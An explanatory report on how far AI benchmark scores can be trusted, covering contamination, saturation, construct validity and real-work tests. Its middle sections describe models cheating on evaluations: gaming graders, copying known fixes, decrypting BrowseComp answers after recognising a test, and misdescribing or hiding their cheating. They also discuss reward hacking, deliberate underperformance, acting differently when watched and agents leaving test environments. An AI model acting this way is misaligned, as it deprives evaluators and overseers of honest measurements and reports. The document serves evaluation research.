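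Reworded copies of test questions can raise scores even when they are rare in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate a given MBPP item. They trained three models on data that included duplicates of half the items in MuSR, another benchmark, with each item duplicated at that rate. These models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than versions trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean version got worse during training.

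### How far scores fall on unfamiliar items

Chen and colleagues disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified without changing what the code does. They renamed files and functions, reordered and rewrote some of the code, and reworded the bug reports.

| Model | Original | Disguised | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
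| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Gemini's result covers only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation, so it probably overstates the drop on the whole benchmark. Rewording the bug reports alone lowered the other three models' scores by at most 2 points. Renaming alone lowered them by 6.0 to 7.4 points, which suggests that the models relied on familiarity with the projects. This is consistent with earlier research by Liang and colleagues (2025), in which models given only a bug report named the faulty file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but no more than 53% of the time on other projects.

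The disguise may also have made the tasks harder. As a check, the researchers applied it to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, and the model solved 19 (17.3%) with or without it. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini solved about a quarter fewer tasks with the disguise. The same proportional drop here would be only four or five tasks, and chance could easily hide a difference that small. A model's familiarity with a popular project is also useful to people who work on that project, though not to a company whose code is private.

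Scores on DeepSWE also drop when its tasks change, even though the tasks are original. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a replication in which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The scores may have fallen because both models trained on similar tasks, but the altered versions could also be harder.

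In *Puzzling-Bench*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that current models scored 6 to 24 points lower on recent puzzles from an online forum than on old ones. Only 56 puzzles were recent, so each score on them has a standard error of about 6 points. Three of the nine models had training data that ran into June 2026, when some of these puzzles were already online. The forum's puzzles may also have become harder over the years.

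Forecasting questions are a special case because ordinary news reports reveal the answers. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models were 5 to 26 points more accurate on events settled before their training data ended than on events settled afterward. Accuracy on the earlier events is therefore a poor measure of forecasting skill.

Other comparisons find little or no inflation. *InteractBench* (2026) reports no sudden fall in scores on newer competitive programming problems for six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) finds no consistent drop on recent exams for doctors and dentists. Medical exams test much the same knowledge every year, so a model can do well on a new exam without having seen it. Training on old exams could therefore raise scores on new ones, which this comparison would not detect.

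*FIRE-Bench* (2026) compares two models' performance on 40 research tasks from before and after their training data ended. It finds no consistent advantage on the older tasks among tasks of similar difficulty, but the groups are small and the results vary widely. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) tests whether models released after AIME 2025 did better on it than their MATH-500 scores would predict. The 90 results show a small advantage, but without contamination, an advantage at least that large would still arise by chance about 15% of the time. Contamination could still have modestly raised AIME scores.

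## What happens to a measurement when the model cheats on the test?

A model can pass a benchmark without doing the tasks, even if it has never trained on them, by looking up the answers during the test or exploiting a weakness in the grader. Contamination happens before the test, when the developer trains the model on the items. New items protect against memorised answers, but a new benchmark with a weak grader is as easy to cheat on as an old one. Cheating is also easier to spot afterwards than contamination, because harnesses usually record every command a model runs, while a memorised answer can look like ordinary work.

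In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) say that a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the task really works, which makes the result invalid. The model does not have to intend to deceive. Hamin and Edelman divide cheating into "grader gaming" and "solution contamination". The second term covers answers that a model finds during the test, not in its training data. The problem mainly affects agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. NIST, the US standards institute, explains that a model that can run code has many more ways to reach a solution the tester did not intend.

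### How training can teach a model to cheat

Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic graders. The model attempts each task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did in the attempts that passed the grader. If a shortcut passes, the model becomes more likely to use it again, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

Suppose a model passes a hard programming task in 10% of its honest attempts. It also has a shortcut that fools the grader 90% of the time, but it uses the shortcut in only 1% of attempts. The shortcut then produces 8% of the passes. If each round of training sets the shortcut's share of attempts equal to its share of passes in the previous round, that share rises from 1% to 8%, then to 45%, then to 88%. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but they push in the same direction. If honest attempts also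 passed 90% of the time, the shortcut would have no advantage and its share would stay at 1%.

A model gains most from cheating on hard tasks, and on an impossible task it can earn a reward only by cheating. Faulty training tasks, such as the many in SWE-Gym whose tests reject valid fixes, may make the problem worse.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since companies publish little about their training. When users discovered that models could find later fixes in the project histories supplied with SWE-bench, a member of the benchmark's team wrote on Hacker News that only recent models seemed to be affected, perhaps because of their training. The leak was a bug, which the team fixed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models for the British government, also suspects training. Its July 2026 report, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, found no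 clear relation between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. One of the starkest cases occurred on a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible.

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes tests at Cursor, the coding-tool company, in which telling models to keep working without stopping made them try to cheat more often.

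### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do without help, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

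| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs. To see how the treatment of cheating can matter so much, suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person eight hours. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so this model's horizon would be below eight hours under the first rule, exactly eight under the second and above eight under the third.

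METR normally counts cheating as failure. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, and a customer who wanted working software would not have received it. This rule also means that a developer gains nothing when its model is caught cheating. But the rule can underestimate a model's ability, because the model may cheat on a task it could have done properly.

Discarding the attempts treats them as missing data, which is reasonable if cheating is unrelated to whether the model could have done the task honestly. But models probably cheat more on tasks they find hard, in which case discarding the attempts removes likely failures and raises the score. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The resulting interval is so wide that its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time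 work.

Counting cheating as success can be reasonable, because the line between cheating and resourcefulness depends on instructions that a model may have misunderstood, and finding a hole in a test can take technical skill. It also avoids relying on a detector that may flag honest work. The resulting score is an upper limit on what the model might have achieved honestly, though in this case the limit was far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

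METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, because the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. The confidence intervals do not include that uncertainty. Even 11.3 hours could be too high, since any cheating METR missed counted as success.

METR relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It also believed that the model fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI, the model's developer, had shared the benchmark scores used in this safety judgement and had the right to review METR's post before publication.

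### How often models cheat

Hamin and Edelman used an AI tool to search CAISI's records of past tests for cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, models passed by looking up newer versions of the code in at least 0.1% of runs and by disabling checks in at least 0.2%. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, they passed with help from answers on the web in at least 0.3% of runs. The rate was higher, at least 4.8%, on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where models must exploit a particular security flaw. Some models crashed the target server instead, and the grader accepted this.

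A rate of 0.3% hardly changes a benchmark score, but it is an average over many models. On Cybench, CAISI traced three of the passes to GPT-5 and one to o3, and found none from Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek's R1 or the other models it checked. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

AISI tested five newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, and all five sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. AISI's figures include failed attempts, whereas CAISI counted only successful ones, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't show how much cheating has increased. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability scores. To the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those scores.

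All these rates are minimums because the AI monitors that search the transcripts miss some cases. Asking the model is also unreliable. The models in AISI's study described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents also acted outside their test environments in several incidents in 2026, one of which led AISI to pause its highest-risk cyber tests.

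### Benchmarks that could be cheated

A benchmark can be insecure even if models rarely cheat on it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to look for ways to score highly on a benchmark without doing its tasks. Each attack had to go through the benchmark's official software and use only information and actions available to a model during a test.

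The researchers tried BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks for agents. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, without solving a single task. On the tenth, AgentBench, the attack worked on less than 90% of the tasks. BenchJack found 219 flaws in total, most of which affected either one task or a whole benchmark.

A second agent tried to repair the benchmarks. Its repairs stopped almost all the original attacks, but BenchJack often found new ones. After one round, the share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues ran three rounds of repairs on the four that had improved most, which brought the share below 10% on each and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. These benchmarks had kept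 the model and the grader further apart from the start. The researchers think that only a redesign will help benchmarks where the two share a computing process.

Anthropic's Claude Code carried out both the attacks and the repairs. A result of zero therefore means only that this attacker found nothing more, and a stronger one might still find something.

The study shows that models could cheat on these benchmarks, but it doesn't show that published scores are false. BenchJack was told to find an attack and could study the benchmark's code in advance, while a model in an ordinary test is told to do the task. On SWE-bench Verified, BenchJack could exploit nearly every task, but CAISI found successful cheating in only about 0.3% of runs.

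Wang and colleagues mention one published score that was inflated. The developers of the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 reported 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' histories. Without those answers, it would have scored about 61%, or somewhat more if it could have solved some of those tasks itself.

### Answers found during the test

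SWE-Bench Pro provides stronger evidence that cheating has raised the scores of leading models. Its software gave models each project's full history, including the human fix. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve's audit found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each copied the fix in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed, while most other models ignored the history. The audit covered only about 90 runs per model, so 12% is about 11 runs.

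Cursor examined all 731 tasks. An AI auditor read the transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 at its "max" setting and judged that in 63% of successful runs, the model had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web, instead of working it out. Cursor then removed the project histories, blocked most internet access and reran the tests. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

These figures help check METR's scoring rules. Opus 4.8 would have scored about 32% if Cursor had counted the retrieved fixes as failures, compared with 87% when they count as successes. With most ways of finding the answer blocked, the model scored 73%, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of the tasks where it had retrieved a fix without copying. A model may therefore cheat on tasks it can already solve.

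Some of the 14 points it lost may not reflect a lack of skill either. A model that copies the human fix passes even Pro's overly strict tests, while one that writes its own correct fix may fail them. The restrictions may also have blocked documentation a programmer would normally use.

Cursor ran the same comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of SWE-bench that covers several programming languages:

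| Model and effort setting | Open test | Restricted test | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8 scored 14.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 on the open test but only 6.0 points higher on the restricted test, so about 60% of the apparent progress disappeared. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, scored higher than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 on the open test but lower than both on the restricted one.

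Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because it sells a rival model and promotes its private CursorBench as less vulnerable to copying. But the results did not favor its own model, Composer, which fell from 74.7% to 54.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, the largest drop of any model. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), a paper by researchers at three Chinese institutions, reports a similar drop. One of the highest-ranked models lost 21.48 points after the researchers closed the leaks in SWE-Bench Pro.

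Datacurve's and Cursor's results for Opus 4.6 look harder to reconcile. Datacurve often caught the model copying, but it lost less than a point on SWE-Bench Pro under Cursor's restrictions. It may have copied less in Cursor's harness, or copied mainly fixes it could have written itself.

Some outside testers had already guarded against these forms of cheating. In its runs of SWE-Bench Pro, CAIS hid the project histories and blocked GitHub, though it warned that more powerful models might find other ways to cheat. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes similar precautions for that benchmark. The testers' scores are therefore not comparable with companies' scores from tests without these precautions.

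Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index because models had copied fixes. It also replaced the benchmark in its general Intelligence Index, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. Since August, Artificial Analysis has given a score of zero in the coding index to attempts caught cheating on Terminal-Bench, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. A model may still read documentation or install software from the web, and it keeps its points if it searches for the solution, finds nothing and then solves the task. It gets zero if it finds the reference solution, even if it rewrites that solution in its own words.

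BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that test whether a model can find obscure answers online, so testers can't prevent cheating by cutting off the internet. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on it with several agents working together, Anthropic flagged 11 answers that the model had reached in an unintended way. It blocked the pages that leaked the answers and ran those questions again. The model still got 8 of the 11 right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had 11 flagged answers, and it got 5 of those questions right without the leaks. Anthropic lowered its score from 82.62% to 82.07%.

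Most of the leaks for Opus 4.6 came from papers and blog posts that quoted BrowseComp questions, according to pkm-wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, a summary of Anthropic's investigation. In two cases, however, the model suspected that it was being tested and identified the benchmark. The Decoder reports that it did this by going through a list of known benchmarks, then found BrowseComp's encrypted answers and decrypted them with a password from the benchmark's public code.

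### Models that know they are being tested

Models now commonly recognise tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it obeys limits on its actions. OpenAI also says that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

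This awareness distorts capability scores less than it distorts the results of behaviour tests. A model that recognises a mathematics test still has to solve the problems. If it solves them without cheating, the score is good evidence of its ability.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can still distort its capability score in either direction. A model could fail on purpose to seem less capable, and one that recognises a benchmark can look for the answers, as Opus 4.6 did. Jain describes a milder case involving jq, a program for processing data. A model tried to reproduce a bug from 2019, but the test computer had a newer version of jq in which the bug was fixed. The model inferred that a solution existed and searched for it instead of writing its own.

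Behaviour tests are more vulnerable because they are supposed to predict what a model will do in real use. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 10% of situations it believes are real, but never when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises 96% of tests, testers will see it break the rules in only 0.4% of them. AISI's 96% figure does not show that any model behaves this way, since a model can consider that it is being tested without changing what it does.

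Cheating rates have the same weakness, because they too measure how a model behaves. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, much of which was easy to see. METR said it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

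## How well do rising scores track real progress?

A benchmark's scores could mislead even if its items were perfect, no answers had leaked and nobody had cheated. The tasks may have little in common with the work people want a model to do. Scores from different years may also be hard to compare, because companies replace benchmarks once models score near the maximum, and a ten-point gain need not represent the same progress on the old test and the new one.

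### What a test is supposed to measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers test for things they cannot observe directly, such as personality. For example, GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, and a response passes if it exactly matches the reference answer. But a model may fail because it misreads the story, or pass because it was trained on many similar problems, and neither result is good evidence about its reasoning.

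For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. The team found them by searching 46,114 papers and screening the results with GPT-4o mini. Most of the benchmark papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

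One example is AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. The problem writers therefore choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will do on similar problems with awkward numbers.

The reviewers' verdicts involved some judgement. When two of them assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including many in recent launch announcements. A benchmark can also be valid even if its makers never tried to prove it.

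Two standard checks compare benchmarks with one another. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning should rise and fall together (convergent validity) and be distinguishable from scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). But these checks can't reveal a weakness that all the tests share. If every benchmark consists of clearly stated tasks that a program can grade, the scores may agree closely and still be poor evidence of how well models do vaguer work. Researchers have to compare the scores with performance on real work to find that out.

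### Passing tests and doing jobs

METR asked maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, to review AI-written patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them, even after METR adjusted for the fact that they also reject some human fixes. A patch can pass every test and still be hard to read or cause problems elsewhere in the code. However, the models dated from 2024 and 2025, and unlike human programmers, they had no chance to revise their work after criticism.

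Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research. Staff graded each result against a list of what they would expect from a human colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average, though every one of their results would still have needed revision. For instance, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

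*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models. In the November results, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task. In research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

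These tasks come from one small organisation, so the 17-point gap may not hold in other workplaces. The average score is also a poor guide to progress over time. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If the testers keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the average could stay at 65% while AI takes over more of the job.

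The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newer models had a better harness, so improvements in the models may not account for the whole rise. Fable 5 still failed 84% of these projects, compared with less than 20% of tasks on SWE-Bench Pro.

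### Easy questions, every time

Most benchmarks report how often a model succeeds in a single attempt. Someone who wants to automate a process also needs to know how often the model will fail on simple tasks. If a process has 20 steps, a model gets each one right 97% of the time, and the errors are independent, the model will complete the process without an error about 54% of the time.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), mostly from Google DeepMind, designed a benchmark to measure this kind of reliability, using 544 questions that most people can answer. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and the strictest score counts a family only if the model answers all four variants correctly across repeated runs.

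The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly in a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% on the strict score. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra time to reason helped much less than on text.

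These figures understate how well models do on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, and looked for failures that would seem absurd. The selection may also have affected the ranking, because two of the five models came from Google, two from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. A question that only a Google model failed could therefore get in. People make careless mistakes too, so a fair comparison with human workers would give them the same questions repeatedly.

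### Full marks and small samples

A saturated benchmark can no longer measure progress. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (a recent version of the abstract puzzle test), and 100% on ExploitBench. Even a much better model could hardly score higher on these three.

The hardest benchmarks also tend to be small, so they measure differences between good models imprecisely. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected benchmark has 43 problems in this tier, two of them public, which leaves 41 for testing. Claude Fable 5 solved 36 of these, or 88%. The 95% confidence interval for that score, calculated with the Wilson method, is 74% to 95%.

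GPT-6 Astra's exact score was 97.6%, according to the newsletter Latent Space, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems, four more than Fable solved. Because both models attempted the same problems, it is better to compare them on the problems that only one of them solved than to use the margins on their separate scores. If the problem that Astra missed was one of the five that Fable missed, there were four such problems, all in Astra's favour. Two equally good models would split four problems that unevenly, in either direction, one time in eight. Astra is probably better at these problems, but this result alone is weak evidence for it.

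### One scale from many benchmarks

Epoch AI tries to get round saturation by combining many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method resembles the one Arena uses to rate models, except that models compete against benchmarks instead of each other. Each model m has a capability C_m. Each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope a_b, which describes how sharply scores on it rise with capability. The predicted score is

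1 / (1 + e^(−a_b(C_m − D_b))).

Software then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. The table shows what the formula predicts for two imaginary benchmarks with difficulties of 150 and 170 and a slope of 0.1.

| Model's capability | Score on the easier benchmark | Score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 27% | 5% |
| 150 | 50% | 12% |
| 160 | 73% | 27% |
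| 170 | 88% | 50% |
| 180 | 95% | 73% |

Suppose an old model took only the easier test and scored 27%, while a new one took only the harder test and scored 73%. Their scores cannot be compared directly. But if a third model took both tests and scored 88% and 50%, its results link the two scales, and the new model is 40 points ahead of the old one on the linked scale.

A single index score can track progress only to the extent that one number describes a model's ability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that models' relative scores differ by subject. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall on the ECI, which combines many benchmarks, and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software benchmarks alone, Claude leads 167 to 164, while Astra reaches 170 on mathematics. A two-point overall lead can therefore come from the mix of benchmarks in the index, but that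 mix is a much less plausible explanation for the gap of about 22 points between models of different generations.

The formula also sets every benchmark's maximum score at 100%, which models can't reach when some items are faulty. Before Epoch AI corrected the errors in FrontierMath, even a perfect model might have scored little more than 60%. A formula without this lower cap will overestimate the benchmark's difficulty and tend to underestimate the strongest models. Contamination has the opposite effect, and if new models have trained on material from most of the benchmarks in the index, adding more benchmarks won't cancel out the error.

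Finally, the method assumes that equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of progress. In the table, a rise from 140 to 150 adds 23 points to the score on the easier benchmark, and a rise from 170 to 180 adds 7. Both count as ten points of capability because of the shape of the curve the index uses. With a different curve, the same scores could fit a different history of progress, so any claim that progress on the ECI has doubled in speed depends partly on the choice of curve.

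### When the long tasks run out

METR's time horizon is measured in a more natural unit, hours of human work. METR fits a similar curve to a model's successes and failures, using the logarithm of task length instead of difficulty. The estimate is most precise when the suite has many tasks close to the model's horizon, with a mix of passes and failures among them.

METR's earlier suite had 228 tasks, but only five took a person more than 16 hours. A success rate on five tasks has a standard error of up to 22 percentage points, and a single faulty task can change the rate by 20 points. When a model passes nearly all the shorter tasks, its time horizon depends mostly on those five and on the assumption that the fitted curve keeps its shape beyond them. This is one reason METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was so uncertain, even apart from the question of how to count cheating.

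Such a suite is hard to keep up to date. In METR's original chart, the time horizon doubled every four months. At that pace, it would grow from 16 hours to 128 in a year. That is more than three weeks of full-time work, and to time the tasks properly METR would have to pay several skilled people to do each one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since reported results from an updated METR suite. It includes much longer tasks, but METR has estimated how long people would need for them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

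Critics object more to the kind of tasks METR uses than to their number. Most tasks in the original suite had clear instructions and could be graded by a program, which is the kind of task models learn most easily through reinforcement learning. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's chart with figures on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. The projected length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found.

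Naam's comparison is less direct than it looks. Its METR figures are time horizons estimated from ECI scores rather than measured. The companies' internal tasks are also a different sample, since employees decide which tasks to give an AI. But a much simpler comparison suggests the same conclusion. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This puts their time horizon on that work at roughly three hours, less than a third of METR's lowest estimate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

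METR examined this objection in its original 2025 study. It rated tasks for messiness, meaning features of real work such as unclear goals or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner ones. If that is still true, METR's chart overstates the length of job a model can take on, but not how quickly that length is growing.

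The updated suite also includes more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the results useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the change and said the results didn't surprise him, but thought much more work was needed. These tasks show that models still lag on judgement, but METR needs results from several generations of models to tell whether the gap is closing.

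### Problems nobody has solved

FrontierMath Erdős avoids several of these difficulties. Epoch AI introduced this benchmark of 68 unsolved problems after finding the errors in FrontierMath. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about the problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, chose the 68 from 652 that were still open in August 2026. He picked those whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

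*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a benchmark meant as a controlled alternative to companies' announcements of mathematical discoveries. The mathematician Terence Tao had pointed out that companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose the cost or how much people helped. The benchmark uses problems that were unsolved, so models couldn't have memorised the solutions. Every model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours and no human help, and must write a proof or disproof in Lean. A separate checker verifies the proof on a computer the model can't reach, and rejects tricks such as proving a slightly different statement.

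GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none, and neither did two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Two successes out of 68 would normally be weak evidence that one model is better than another. A model that solves 3% of such problems on average would score zero about 13% of the time. But Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets or a different harness:

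| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, and the other four models failed both, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. The most famous of the five problems is problem 1, which dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two groups of members have the same sum, and the question is how small the largest member can be. Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture about this.

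The table also shows that the score depends on the budget. Across all its attempts, Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 to get five solutions, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Astra scored 3% with a budget of $300 a problem, and a company willing to spend more would get further. The score may also understate a model's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean, especially if the argument relies on known results that Lean's library doesn't contain. The benchmark also tests only whether a model can solve problems, while in much of mathematics finding the right question is harder.

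The benchmark has a more serious weakness as a measure of progress over time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. Future models may train on these solutions. Epoch AI plans to leave out any problem solved before a model's training data ends and to compare all models on the rest. That is the right way to deal with contamination, but it removes the easiest problems first. If all 17 are removed, Astra scores zero on the remaining 51. Each new generation of models would then be tested on a smaller and harder set, on which earlier models would appear to have made no progress.

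### Predicting text

Perplexity avoids these problems with individual items because it doesn't use questions. It measures how well a language model predicts text, which is what models learn to do in pretraining, the first stage of their training. A tester gives the model text it hasn't seen and records the probability p that it gave to each word, or piece of a word, that came next. The average of −ln p is called the loss, or log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to that power. If a model gave every correct word a probability of one quarter, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words.

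Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, so the text itself is the reference answer and nobody can dispute it. Sampling error is small because a long text contains many words, and even the best models are far from predicting every one. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing companies' models and setting shared safety standards. The companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. To start, Pachocki published the results of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of the company's own code. A response quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* gives one reason to prefer such limits to limits on computing power, which would miss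 much of the recent progress because it comes from using computing power more efficiently.

METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found a sharp break in February 2026 (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. Perplexity itself went from falling by about 2% a year to falling by about 14% a year. The usual scaling laws, which predict how loss falls as companies use more data and computing power, would have suggested a slowdown.

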